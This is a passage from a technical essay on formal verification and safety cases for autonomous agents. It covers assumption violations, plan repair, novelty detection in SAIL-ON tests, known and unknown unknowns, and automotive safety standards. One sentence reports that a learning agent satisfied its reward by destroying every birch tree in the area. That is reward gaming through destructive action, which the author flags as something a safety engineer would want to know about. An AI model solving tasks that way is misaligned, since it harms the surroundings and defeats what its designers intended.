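The first classification fits Exponent's findings better. If those three errors led the car to continue, correct values would presumably have led it to stop, even without a term for a person underneath. The second is still useful to an engineer redesigning the pullover, because the car should check that nobody is under it before it moves. That condition almost always holds in ordinary driving but is much less likely to hold just after a collision with a pedestrian, so engineers should estimate how reliable a fallback's assumptions are in the situations that trigger it, not over all driving.

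### Letting the guarantee weaken gradually

Stopping can be dangerous, and for a system such as air traffic control it may not be possible. Bloem and colleagues therefore want a system to do more than satisfy A → G. They set four goals, "Be Correct", "Don't be Lazy", "Never Give Up" and "Cooperate", and A → G requires only the first. In their flight control example, a system that meets the second goal would ignore the 101st plane or serve every plane a little more slowly, instead of serving none.

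One approach, robust synthesis, measures how badly the environment breaks the assumptions and how badly the system then breaks its guarantees. The synthesis tool looks for a program that minimizes the worst-case ratio of the second to the first, so that a small violation of the assumptions causes only a small failure of the guarantees. For rules of the form "never X", a natural measure is the number of time steps in which the rule is broken, but this doesn't work for rules of the form "eventually Y".

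The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second begins to brake 75 metres from a stationary car. If we ignore reaction time, it has just enough room to stop at the assumed braking rate of 6 metres per second squared.

| Actual braking rate (m/s²) | Shortfall (m/s²) | Extra distance needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 m | 3.9 m/s |
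| 5.5 | 0.5 | 6.8 m | 8.7 m/s |
| 5 | 1 | 15 m | 12.2 m/s |
| 3 | 3 | 75 m | 21.2 m/s |

A small shortfall causes a small failure when the failure is measured by distance. But speed is closer to what injures people, and a shortfall of less than 2 per cent causes a collision at about 14 kilometres per hour. A 5-metre buffer would prevent the collision in the first row but not in the others.

Another approach limits how often the environment may break an assumption. The resilient strategies of Neider and colleagues tolerate a certain number of disturbances in total. Bloem and colleagues describe a version by Ehlers and Topcu that tolerates up to *k* violations between quiet periods, as long as each quiet period gives the system enough time to recover. This suits a driver who presses both pedals by mistake every few weeks, because the count restarts after each quiet period.

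Both approaches plan for the worst case, and Bloem and colleagues note that this can still leave a system doing less than it could. A flight control system might manage far more than 100 planes as long as they don't all signal an emergency at once. A tool that considers only that worst case won't favor a program that performs better under ordinary conditions. "Never Give Up" calls for a program that tries to meet its guarantees whenever the environment allows it.

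All of these methods depend on measuring a violation in the model's vocabulary, and for the car with four percepts, the measured violation on the flooded road is zero.

### Amending the assumption and repairing the plan

If the agent can describe what happened, it can change the assumption to allow that event. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, automate this for robots with synthesized plans. In their introductory example, a robot has to travel from an assembly area to a loading area. An aisle and a walkway connect the two areas, but the robot only has a skill for using the aisle. The specification assumes that an obstacle in the walkway will stay there, but the obstacle moves into the aisle before the robot sets off.

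The method then works as follows:

1. **Detect the violation.** The monitor compares the state before the change, the robot's current action and the state afterwards with every "never X" assumption. It finds that the obstacle has moved, and the robot interrupts its action.
2. **Relax the assumption.** If the broken assumption is □ψ, the program replaces it with □(ψ ∨ *r*), where *r* describes exactly the change that has just occurred.
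3. **Plan again.** The program tries to synthesise a new strategy from the present state. If it succeeds, the robot continues.
4. **Search for new skills.** If no strategy exists, the program picks existing skills at random and changes where they start or end, until the task becomes possible. Here it finds a skill that takes the robot through the walkway. It then discards any new skills that the task doesn't need.
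5. **Turn the skill into movement.** A motion planner works out how to carry out the new skill. If it can't, the program rules that skill out and keeps searching.

If the search fails, the robot stops and reports the failure to the user. If it succeeds, the new strategy is again correct by construction, under the amended assumptions.

At step 4, an earlier method by Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit would prompt the user for another assumption, for example that the obstacle will always eventually leave the aisle, and the robot would then wait. That is simpler, but no monitor can refute an assumption of this form, so the robot might wait forever without an alarm. Meng and Kress-Gazit instead give the robot more abilities and assume less about the environment.

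They demonstrated the method on Stretch, a small mobile robot with an arm. It had to take a cup to one table if the cup was empty and to another if it was full, without hitting a block, a stone or a cone. Three assumptions failed during a single run.

| What happened | Time to relax the assumption | Time to find new skills | Time to plan again | What the robot then did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moved the stone to the place where the robot was going to put the block | 0.4 s | 16 s | 1.1 s | Put the block where the stone had been |
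| The full cup became empty while the robot was carrying it | 0.4 s | 10.7 s | 1.4 s | Turned back by a new route |
| Someone moved the cone into the robot's path | 0.5 s | 95 s | 2.6 s | Drove around it |

The search is random, so how long it takes and what it finds vary between runs. In another run of the second case, it took 38 seconds but found one new skill instead of two. These delays are acceptable for a robot that can stand still in a workshop. But a car at 30 metres per second would travel almost 3 kilometres in 95 seconds, so it would need a fallback to keep it safe during the search.

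The relaxation in step 2 is deliberately narrow. It allows the stone to make the same move again only when everything else is in the same place and the robot performs the same action. If the stone moves somewhere else, the monitor will report another violation and the process will start again, so the robot doesn't learn the more useful rule that people move stones. The narrowness helps if the sensors are wrong, because one false reading adds only one unnecessary possibility to the model.

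Meng and Kress-Gazit describe two kinds of violation that their method cannot repair. In the first, the robot's motors or position sensing are too unreliable for it to carry out a new skill. In the second, the violation itself breaks a safety rule, as when the obstacle enters the aisle while the robot is there.

The method also keeps the original vocabulary. The model has one yes-or-no term for each combination of a listed object and a listed region, so an unlisted forklift could not appear in *r*. The demonstration avoided most sensing problems because a motion-capture system located the objects and a person reported through a keyboard whether the cup was empty.

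### Learning to use something new

Goel and colleagues designed RAPid-Learn for cases where recombining known actions is not enough. When an action in the plan fails to have its expected effect, the agent practises until it finds another way to continue. In each attempt, it follows the old plan up to the failure and then experiments. It receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching a state from which its planner can complete the task, and a penalty of 350 if it gets past the failed step but has made the task impossible, for instance by using up its materials. Every other step carries a penalty of 1.

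Practising at random would take a long time, so the agent tries new actions and the failed action more often than others. It also begins some attempts by walking up to a new object. The table compares one version of RAPid-Learn with a standard method that adapts a previously trained neural network. The novelties are from the Minecraft-like world where the agent makes pogo sticks.

| Novelty | RAPid-Learn: steps to adapt | Success afterwards | Standard method: steps to adapt | Success afterwards |
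|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a new kind of tree gives rubber | 28,500 | 95% | Never adapted | – |
| The agent must find an axe to cut trees | 2,350 | 95% | 98,000 | 90% |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must find water | 8,610 | 98% | 167,000 | 90% |
| The agent must scrape planks from trees instead of cutting them | 6,820 | 86% | 68,600 | 93% |

RAPid-Learn adapted at least ten times faster in these cases, though in the last one it succeeded less often afterwards. But an agent can take thousands of practice steps only in a simulation or somewhere mistakes do little harm. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that experimenting costs much more with real robots.

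The agent also had help with its vocabulary. Its simulated sensor has a separate channel for every object that could appear, including those that count as novel, and the environment adds any new actions to the agent's list. The agent had to learn what the rubber tree was for, but its programmers had already given the tree a channel in its input.

The agent learns a neural network that chooses movements, but it doesn't learn a new term. To get rubber, for example, the agent has to stand one block away from the tree. After training, the network makes it stand in the right place, although its planner still has no predicate for "one block away". Goel and colleagues were still working on turning such a skill into an operator that a planner could reason about.

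Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, built RAPid-Learn into a larger agent that does revise its symbols. It compares the predicted result of each action with the actual one. If only some of the expected effects occur, it rewrites the action's description and plans again. If none occur, it has several strategies:

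- Repeat the action, in case the failure was a fluke.
- Add a precondition. If a tree won't break, the agent might try holding a tool first.
- Try other known actions on the same object, or the same action on a similar object.
- Use RAPid-Learn to find a new way to achieve the effect.

When the agent meets a new kind of character, it tries the actions that work on characters it already knows. If one of these actions has an unexpected effect, such as the character handing over a finished pogo stick, the agent records a new operator that its planner can use.

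In one test, newly introduced birch trees gave no rubber, and the agent sometimes chose them and failed. With RAPid-Learn, it solved the problem by destroying every birch in the area so that its planner could choose only oaks. This satisfied the reward, but a safety engineer would want to know about such a solution before the agent used it outside a game.

Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues state that the architecture cannot handle new concepts or new basic categories, or detect anything its sensors don't register, such as sound. The agent's forms of representation are fixed, so it can add facts, names and operators but cannot invent a new way of describing the world. If its actions are irreversible, its experiments may also remove every route to the goal. The old proof does not cover a model revised in any of these ways.

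### Tests with hidden novelties

Someone who designs both an agent and its tests may unintentionally prepare the agent for those tests. To avoid this, DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which ran from 2019 to 2023, put a firewall between the ten teams that designed agents and the six evaluation teams that devised the novelties, as Holder and colleagues describe. By the end, each agent had to cope with all eight types of novelty in three domains and in a separate military one.

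Each trial began with normal games. At a point unknown to the agent, the evaluators introduced a novelty that stayed for the rest of the trial. They measured two things separately:

- **Detection:** whether the agent reported the novelty after it began and not before, and how many games this took.
- **Reaction:** the agent's score after the novelty began, divided by the score that an ordinary agent without any novelty handling had achieved before it.

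Holder and colleagues report that agents' reaction to novelty did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents did well without adapting because their methods never relied on the detail that had changed. The teams also developed ways for agents to characterise a novelty, or describe what had changed, but this did not significantly improve adaptation.

The results of Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues in Polycraft illustrate the first finding. Their evaluation used 288 novelties. The designers knew 216 of them while developing the agent, and a separate team kept the other 72 secret. The basic agent in the table uses only symbolic reasoning, and the behaviour model predicts what other characters will do.

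| Agent | Correctly detected trials | Trials with a false alarm | Games in which it reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 83.3% | 3.2% | 64.4% |
| With behaviour model | 86.1% | 6.1% | 64.0% |
| With RAPid-Learn | 84.7% | 2.3% | 66.6% |
| With both | 88.7% | 1.6% | 61.9% |

The agent with both additions was the best at detecting novelties and the worst at reaching its goal. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues think its experiments changed how other characters behaved, and that it mistook these changes for further novelties and spent time investigating them. They ran each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

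An agent can succeed without detecting a novelty. In one case, a rival character began to collect diamonds before anything else, which could have left none for the agent. The basic agent did not detect this change, but it still did well because its planner also happened to put diamonds first.

A verified agent still needs to detect novelty, because an engineer who relies on a proof needs to know when the proof has stopped applying, even if the agent is still performing well. SAIL-ON scored agents on how well they performed a task, and an agent can score well on that measure by luck, without detecting novelty. An engineer can also use a description of the novelty to work out which assumption to revise, even if it doesn't help the agent in the next game.

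Secrecy mattered for testing detectors. In a separate test, the architecture's image-based detector raised false alarms in 19 per cent of normal games from a set its designers knew. With the same threshold, it raised them in about 30 per cent of normal games from an outside team, although it also detected a larger share of that team's novelties. Holder and colleagues note that secrecy makes the results difficult for reviewers to check.

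### Do the results separate the two kinds?

Neither SAIL-ON's measures nor the Polycraft categories distinguish a broken assumption from a missing term. The table shows six of the ten categories, with one example of each and the basic agent's results.

| Category | Example | Correctly detected trials | Games in which it reached its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | A fence blocks the way to the trees | 95.9% | 82.9% |
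| Environment | Wind alters the player's movement | 92.2% | 41.1% |
| Attributes | A new kind of tree gives no rubber | 86.7% | 58.5% |
| Relations | Traders appear in different places | 96.3% | 48.4% |
| Goals | The rival looks for different materials | 70.0% | 81.2% |
| Actions | The rival trades in place of the traders | 61.1% | 94.4% |

The agent needs new terms to describe the fence and the wind, while the changes to the traders and the rival involve only things it already knows. Both groups include good and bad results, so neither kind looks clearly harder. But a single example does not show how many novelties of each kind a category contains, and the tasks also differ in difficulty for other reasons.

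The other experiments do not fill the gap. Meng and Kress-Gazit tested three broken assumptions and no missing terms. RAPid-Learn's novelties mostly involve new objects or actions, but it was tested in a different world with a different measure of success, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

The tests also cover mostly the easier forms of missing term. In Polycraft, the agent receives symbolic descriptions of objects and characters, so a fence appears in its input as a new name, while the flood in the cruise-control example does not. Good results with new names are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle novelties that leave its percepts unchanged.

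Evaluators could separate the two kinds of novelty with little extra work. They already know what each novelty changes, and they could ask the designers for the agent's vocabulary at the start of a trial. They could then apply the three questions to each novelty and report results separately for each outcome. Until they do, an assessor who reads that an agent reached its goal in 64 per cent of games should ask which novelties that average covers and sort them by whether the agent's vocabulary can describe them.

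## Placing both kinds in a safety case: known and unknown unknowns

Whoever decides whether the agent may be used has to consider the proofs, monitors, estimates and test results together. The usual document for this is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Safety engineers often call whatever the argument misses "unknown unknowns". The distinction between known and unknown unknowns does not match the one between broken assumptions and terms missing from the model's vocabulary, and this affects how one should write the argument.

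### From weapons budgets to safety

The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous on 12 February 2002, when the US Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, used it at a press briefing about Iraq. Engineers had been using it for decades, at first mostly to explain why weapons cost more than planned. A history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office describes a 1968 study by the aerospace industry. One participant, Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, said contractors were aware of some technical unknowns and could estimate fairly precisely what it would cost to solve them, but could not do this for "unanticipated unknowns". On the C-5A transport plane, for example, brakes made of the standard materials proved inadequate, and beryllium ones had to be developed.

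In the same year, the US general William Bunker called the two kinds "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns", and the industry soon shortened the second to "unk-unks". Gilbert Fitzhugh, who had chaired a presidential panel on defence, used the short form before the Senate in December 1971. According to Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place a price on an unknown* (2021), he thought it should be axiomatic that nobody can price an unknown.

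People were using these terms in discussions of safety by 1979. An engineer named D'Appolonia told a public inquiry into uranium mining in British Columbia that known unknowns are conditions one can reasonably anticipate but cannot quantify from experience. Unknown unknowns might be more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them.

Drake's known unknowns had a cost estimate, but D'Appolonia's had no number. People can therefore know of a hazard without being able to quantify it. For example, a carmaker may know that roads flood without knowing how often. This is an unquantified risk, or "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. An unknown unknown is a hazard that the people responsible for a system have not thought of.

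The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how easy it is to confuse the two. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (Fauriat, 2026), whose prose a language model generated under Fauriat's direction, presents the accident as a failure of the engineers' model, which gave too little weight to the effect of cold on the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a study for NASA, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett point out that people knew before the accident that O-rings could fail at low temperatures but underestimated the danger. They therefore call the risk "underappreciated" instead of unknown. Both accounts can be right, because engineers may know a fact and still leave it out of the model they calculate with.

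### Aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty

Many safety engineers now use a more technical division of uncertainty into three kinds. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) applies this division to automated driving and explains it using an imaginary universe with two planets. The last column below applies it to the cruise-control car.

| Kind of uncertainty | Meaning | The planets | The car |
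|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | Randomness within a probabilistic model | Where a planet is at a given moment | How fast the driver reacts varies from day to day |
| Epistemic | A gap in knowledge that the modellers are aware of | The model treats each planet as a point, but its mass is uneven | The engineers have measured the braking rate of only ten cars |
| Ontological | Complete ignorance, in the model, of something relevant | A third planet disturbs the other two | The model has no term for water |

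More data reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty, though they give a better estimate of the probabilities, as *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) explains. Fauriat adds that the line between the two depends on where the modeller stops refining. For example, a driver's reaction times look random until someone records how tired the driver is.

Gansch and Adee equate epistemic uncertainty with known unknowns and ontological uncertainty with unknown unknowns. But "ontological uncertainty" covers two cases that an engineer would repair differently. Their own two-planet model already has a term for planets, so a third planet breaks only the unstated assumption that the list was complete. The third car in the traffic model is the same kind of case, while water on the road needs a new term.

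Their other example is a camera system whose designers expected only cars and pedestrians. For the safety analysis, Gansch and Adee add a third possibility, "unknown object", and give it a probability:

| Actual object | Probability | Chance that the system reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.045 |
| Unknown object | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Unknown objects are a tenth of all objects, but they account for 0.07 of the total 0.11 probability that the camera system reports nothing, or nearly two-thirds. (The exact share is uncertain because the paper's probabilities for unknown objects add up to only 0.9.) The calculation shows where the system's omissions come from. But analysts who assign unknown objects a probability of 0.1 have already thought of the possibility, so it is a known unknown to them even though the camera system has no category for it.

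### Unknown to whom?

A safety case therefore needs to specify to whom or to what something is unknown. Gansch and Adee distinguish the vehicle from the organisation that develops it, and the organisation's written models from what individual people know. Water may be missing from the agent's percepts and from the model behind the proof, yet be familiar to everyone in the organisation.

A fact may be known to some people on a project but not to others. Browning, in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, notes that investigations of major disasters commonly find that someone on the project knew the crucial fact but it never reached the people in charge. Aerospace America uses "unknown knowns" for assumptions that exist within an organisation but nobody has consciously recognised or put into words. Many unstated assumptions are of this kind.

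For a safety case, it is most useful to classify unknowns as known or unknown relative to the model behind the proof and to the people who designed the system. The table shows that a novelty can be a known unknown relative to either one and an unknown unknown relative to the other. The agent in the table is the version of the cruise control that lets the driver overrule it.

| | The designers foresaw it | The designers did not foresee it |
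|---|---|---|
| **In the model's vocabulary** | An impatient driver accelerates when the car ahead is too close. | A loose floor mat slides forward and presses both pedals. |
| **Not in the vocabulary** | Someone tows a trailer. The designers left trailers out of the model and forbade towing in the handbook. | A lorry spills live eels, and their slime halves the tyres' grip. |

The equation fits the driver and the eels but not the other two cases. The floor mat breaks the stated rule that both pedals are never pressed together. Whoever wrote that rule was thinking of drivers' feet, but the monitor will still reject the event because it checks only whether both pedals are pressed, not what pressed them. This is a strong reason to write assumptions down even when the people writing them cannot imagine how they would fail.

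The trailer, by contrast, was left out deliberately. The developers of seL4 also left timing out of their confidentiality proof. Such an omission can be sensible, but it needs an entry in the safety case because the proof does not cover it and the monitor will not report it. The risk may also be large even though it was foreseen, since towing may be common.

The last cell is hard to fill because writing an example down makes it foreseen. The eels belong there only for designers who have never thought of them. Once a crash report reaches those designers, the eels move to the cell on the left. They move up only when someone adds a term for slime, or for grip, to the model.

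### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The main international standard on this subject for cars is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, because the specification is inadequate or the sensors and software do not perform well enough. It excludes cybersecurity and faults in electronics, the latter of which are covered by ISO 26262. ISO 21448 applies to driving automation levels 1 to 5. A second edition is being prepared, and ISO registered a working draft in July 2026.

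The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas. Here they are with examples for the cruise-control car:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car ahead brakes on a dry road | The car tows a trailer |
| **Unknown** | A kangaroo jumps out, `safe` disappears and the car stops in time | Slime covers the road |

"Unknown" here means that nobody considered the scenario during design, according to *What Is ISO 21448?*, an explainer by Validas, a company in the field. The rows of this table therefore correspond to the columns of the previous one, and the standard's areas do not show whether the model has a term for something. An assessor of a verified agent has to check that separately.

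Manufacturers can respond to known hazards by modifying the system, restricting its use or handing control to someone else, and then check how much risk remains. They must first search for unknown hazards, for example by driving in varied conditions and simulating unusual scenarios. Once they find a hazard, it counts as known, and they can try to make it harmless. Since no search finds everything, the standard has manufacturers set criteria early on for how much risk may remain, and a separate clause covers evaluating the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard also covers activities after release, when, according to Validas, cars have to be updated once an unknown scenario becomes known.

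Formal methods offer another way to shrink the unknown hazardous area. The proof that covers every combination of percepts covers the kangaroo as well as the deer, so if the sensors detect the animal and the brakes work as assumed, the scenario was harmless before anyone discovered it. A premise about channels can thus move a whole class of scenarios from hazardous to not hazardous while they are still unknown.

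The other relevant standard is UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, with a third edition in 2023. It is built around the safety case and largely lets developers choose their methods. To address unforeseen hazards, it provides long lists of prompts, so developers must consider problems others have already encountered or justify dismissing them. These prompts help most with hazards that are unknown only to the developer's team.

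UL 4600 uses *safety performance indicators* to get feedback from the field. Each is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. Suppose the claim is that the cruise-control car can always brake at 6 metres per second squared. The manufacturer could count the stops in which a car brakes as hard as it can but decelerates at less than that rate, and treat more than one such stop per 100,000 kilometres as evidence against the claim. A flooded road would show up in this count even if nobody crashed and even though no record contained the word "water".

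### A safety argument for the cruise-control agent

The argument below applies to the version that lets the driver overrule the agent. The overall claim is that this version is acceptably safe on dry motorways, at up to 30 metres per second and without a trailer.

| Claim | Evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Proof.** Under the two rules about the driver, once the agent has believed it is safe, it always eventually believes so again or is braking. | Model checking over the ten sets of percepts that the rules allow | "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the agent might brake too late. |
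| **Monitored assumptions.** If the driver breaks a rule, the monitor reports it and the fallback keeps the car safe. | Simulated breaches and tests of the fallback | The driver who takes over may be the one who caused the breach. |
| **Unmonitored assumptions.** `safe` is correct, and the brakes deliver at least 6 metres per second squared. | Sensor and brake tests, and the restriction to dry roads | Something other than water may reduce the grip. |
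| **The unseen remainder.** Hazards missing from the model rarely cause harm in the stated use. | A random sample of motorway driving, with a Good–Turing estimate and its margin of error | The sample comes from one region and one year. |
| **Field reporting.** The manufacturer learns of new hazards and acts before many cars meet them. | Crash reports, braking records and a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing the cars | The car's own log may not show what was new. |

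All five claims are necessary. Keeping monitored and unmonitored assumptions separate is useful because a monitor raises an alarm when its assumption fails, while an unmonitored assumption may fail unnoticed until the crash.

Safety engineers call the entries in the last column defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. Engineers can answer a defeater with further evidence, or change the system or the claim so that the defeater no longer applies. If they can do neither, it stays in the safety case as a residual doubt, and a named person has to accept it or refuse to release the system.

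The engineers should answer the doubt about the proof before release, because the car on the flooded road satisfied the property and was braking when it crashed. They could prove a stronger property, such as that the agent brakes within a fifth of a second of losing `safe`. That would remove the doubt about the agent's decisions but not the doubt about grip.

The doubt about grip is harder to resolve. The engineers might add a rain sensor that switches the cruise control off, but a road can stay flooded after the rain has stopped, so this fix is also open to doubt. They could then measure grip directly, lower the maximum speed, or accept the remaining doubt.

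If use is restricted to dry roads, someone or something has to enforce the restriction. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was designed for, and engineers can describe those conditions in terms the agent has no percepts for. Leahy and colleagues want methods that can distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model represents the envelope wrongly. A car on a flooded road has left the envelope, and a driver who has read the handbook can tell. A slimy road on a sunny day is inside the envelope as written, so a rain sensor would not switch the system off and the driver would have no reason to.

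A log of the agent's percepts would not reveal the slime, so the manufacturer should also keep speeds, camera images and other raw measurements from before each crash. It should collect reports from drivers, police and insurers too, since they can describe things that the agent's vocabulary does not cover.

### Keeping the argument up to date

A safety case goes out of date whenever the software changes or an assumption turns out to be wrong. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose keeping it current throughout a system's life. Their proposal builds on the monitors of Ferrando and colleagues.

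Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. Above one threshold it must slow down, in Caution mode, and above a higher one it must stop and wait for someone to retrieve it. They check its logic with one model checker and use another, PRISM, to calculate probabilities such as the chance of entering a forbidden zone. A plugin turns PRISM's results into a safety argument with one sub-claim for each property, linked to its formula and result. Whenever an engineer saves changes to the list of properties, the plugin reruns PRISM and rewrites the argument.

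This prevents copying errors, but somebody still has to check that each formula matches its description in English. One of the robot's properties is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (radiation is at warning level and the robot is in Caution mode)],

where F means "at some point". It requires only that the two things coincide at least once, with probability 1. A robot that ignored nine warnings and obeyed the tenth would satisfy it. If nobody corrects the formula, the plugin will faithfully produce a fresh safety argument with the same mistake each time.

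Once the system is in use, the plan is for monitors to update the argument. Applied to the cruise-control agent, it would go roughly like this:

1. The driver accelerates without `safe`, and the monitor logs the breach.
2. Software marks the claim that depends on this assumption as reopened and attaches the log to it.
3. Engineers collect the log, any incident reports and any changes to the system, and classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain.
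4. They renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, in an order that depends on cost and on importance for safety. Sometimes it is enough to rerun the model checker, and sometimes people have to review the model by hand.

A claim would also reopen if a confidence score fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before release and designed the rest. The labels that would link claims to monitors still have to be inserted by hand.

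This design is good for broken assumptions. For missing terms, it relies mostly on the incident reports in step 3. Monitoring the percepts will not reopen a claim because of slime, and a confidence score will fall only if it depends on a measurement that slime affects. When a report arrives, a person has to see which claim it concerns, and no claim mentions slime. The recorded doubts help here. Although whoever wrote "Something other than water may reduce the grip" was not thinking of eels, that sentence gives the report a place in the argument.

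One method Abeywickrama and colleagues are considering for calculating confidence is "Baconian", after the philosopher Francis Bacon. It counts how many of the recorded doubts the engineers have eliminated. The total leaves out doubts that nobody recorded, so a score of nine out of ten can be less reassuring than it sounds. If the team then thinks of three more doubts, its score falls to nine out of thirteen, even though its safety case has improved. An assessor should therefore read the list of doubts as well as the score.

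### Can the remainder be given a number?

There is a real disagreement about what to do with the hazards that nobody has found. Benjamin and colleagues think that experience supports a number. They compare how dangerous systems looked on paper with how dangerous they turned out to be:

- **The space shuttle.** In 1982, a consultancy put the chance of losing the crew on a flight at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. An analysis made with hindsight puts it at 1 in 12 for the first flight. Just before the Challenger accident, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted.
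- **Nuclear reactors.** A study in 1975 predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012 there had been three in about 15,000 years, which is four times the predicted rate. Only the accident at Fukushima came from a known type of risk. Those at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl involved causes that the study had not included.
- **Rockets.** Among 19 families of launch vehicle, 28 per cent of the first five launches failed, compared with 7 per cent of all launches.

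They use such figures to derive a *margin ratio*, the risk from unknown and underappreciated causes divided by the risk from known ones. If the ratio is *r* and the total risk must stay below a limit *L*, engineers have to show that the known risk is at most *L*/(1 + *r*). The table gives four of their categories, slightly simplified, and applies them to a hypothetical limit of 10 serious crashes per billion kilometres.

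| System | Margin ratio | Known crashes allowed per billion km |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 10 |
| New, with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | About 1 | 5 |
| New, with unfamiliar technology, significant time pressure and cost or schedule at least as important as safety | About 4 | 2 |
| As above, but with extreme time pressure and cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Up to 9 | 1 |

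Their best argument is that nobody can avoid choosing a ratio. An engineer who compares the calculated risk directly with the limit has in effect chosen a ratio of zero, which the record shows is far too low for a new system.

Fauriat would object that any such number comes from inside some model, and that what the model leaves out "does not appear at all". Methods that average over several models or widen the assumptions still cover only possibilities that somebody chose. Fauriat illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's bird, now usually a turkey, which grows more confident each morning the farmer feeds it and is most confident just before it is killed for the holiday. Instead of a number, Fauriat recommends habits such as imagining that the project has already failed and asking why, inviting hostile reviewers, and exploring more scenarios.

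Fitzhugh's remark about prices makes a similar point, and the answer to it shows that the two sides are discussing different things. Nobody in 1980 could have priced the particular surprises that the Hubble Space Telescope would meet. But Benjamin and colleagues list four large space programmes whose costs grew to between 3 and 4.6 times the original estimate, so doubling or tripling the budget for the next one would have been sensible. A margin of this sort describes a class of projects and doesn't need to describe any single hazard.

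The choice of class is then the weak point, and Fauriat's objection applies to it in full. Most of the data come from rockets and spacecraft. It is far from obvious that a cruise control resembles them, and 125 journeys by car would show almost nothing. Benjamin and colleagues also classify both shuttle disasters as underappreciated risks, so their ratio does not measure unknown unknowns alone.

A risk that has levelled off can also rise again. To comply with a regulation, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the shuttle's fuel tank. More debris then struck the shuttle, and the estimated chance of losing a crew rose by about 80 per cent, so a ratio of zero would have been wrong from the first flight after the change.

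Gansch and Adee take a position between the two. They are willing to put a probability on "unknown object" in an analysis, and they want the decision to release a car to include an argument that ontological uncertainty is low enough. But they doubt that a car can be designed to tolerate much of this uncertainty, because its designers can plan only for what they know about. They put more trust in simple systems, restricted conditions of use and observation in the field.

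I would not make the cruise-control agent's safety case depend on the ratio, but the ratio is a good way to counter the habit of treating the unmodelled risk as zero.

A manufacturer can set a stricter target for the known risks, and rely on restricted use and a gradual release for any risks that target doesn't cover.

The launch records support a gradual release. In the programmes that Benjamin and colleagues examined, the risk halved after about 40 flights, because engineers removed each cause of failure as soon as they found it. Rockets fly one at a time, so engineers can learn from one failure before the next, but they lose that chance if a million cars receive the same software overnight.

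Suppose an unforeseen hazard causes a crash once in 100,000 journeys, and each car makes four journeys a day. A trial with 100 cars would take about 250 days, on average, to produce the first crash. A million cars would produce about 40 on the first day. The trial limits the harm but reveals the hazard slowly, so a manufacturer that expands after six months without a crash may well not have encountered it yet. It is safer to expand in steps, each small enough that the manufacturer could notice a new kind of crash and withdraw the software before many more people were hurt.
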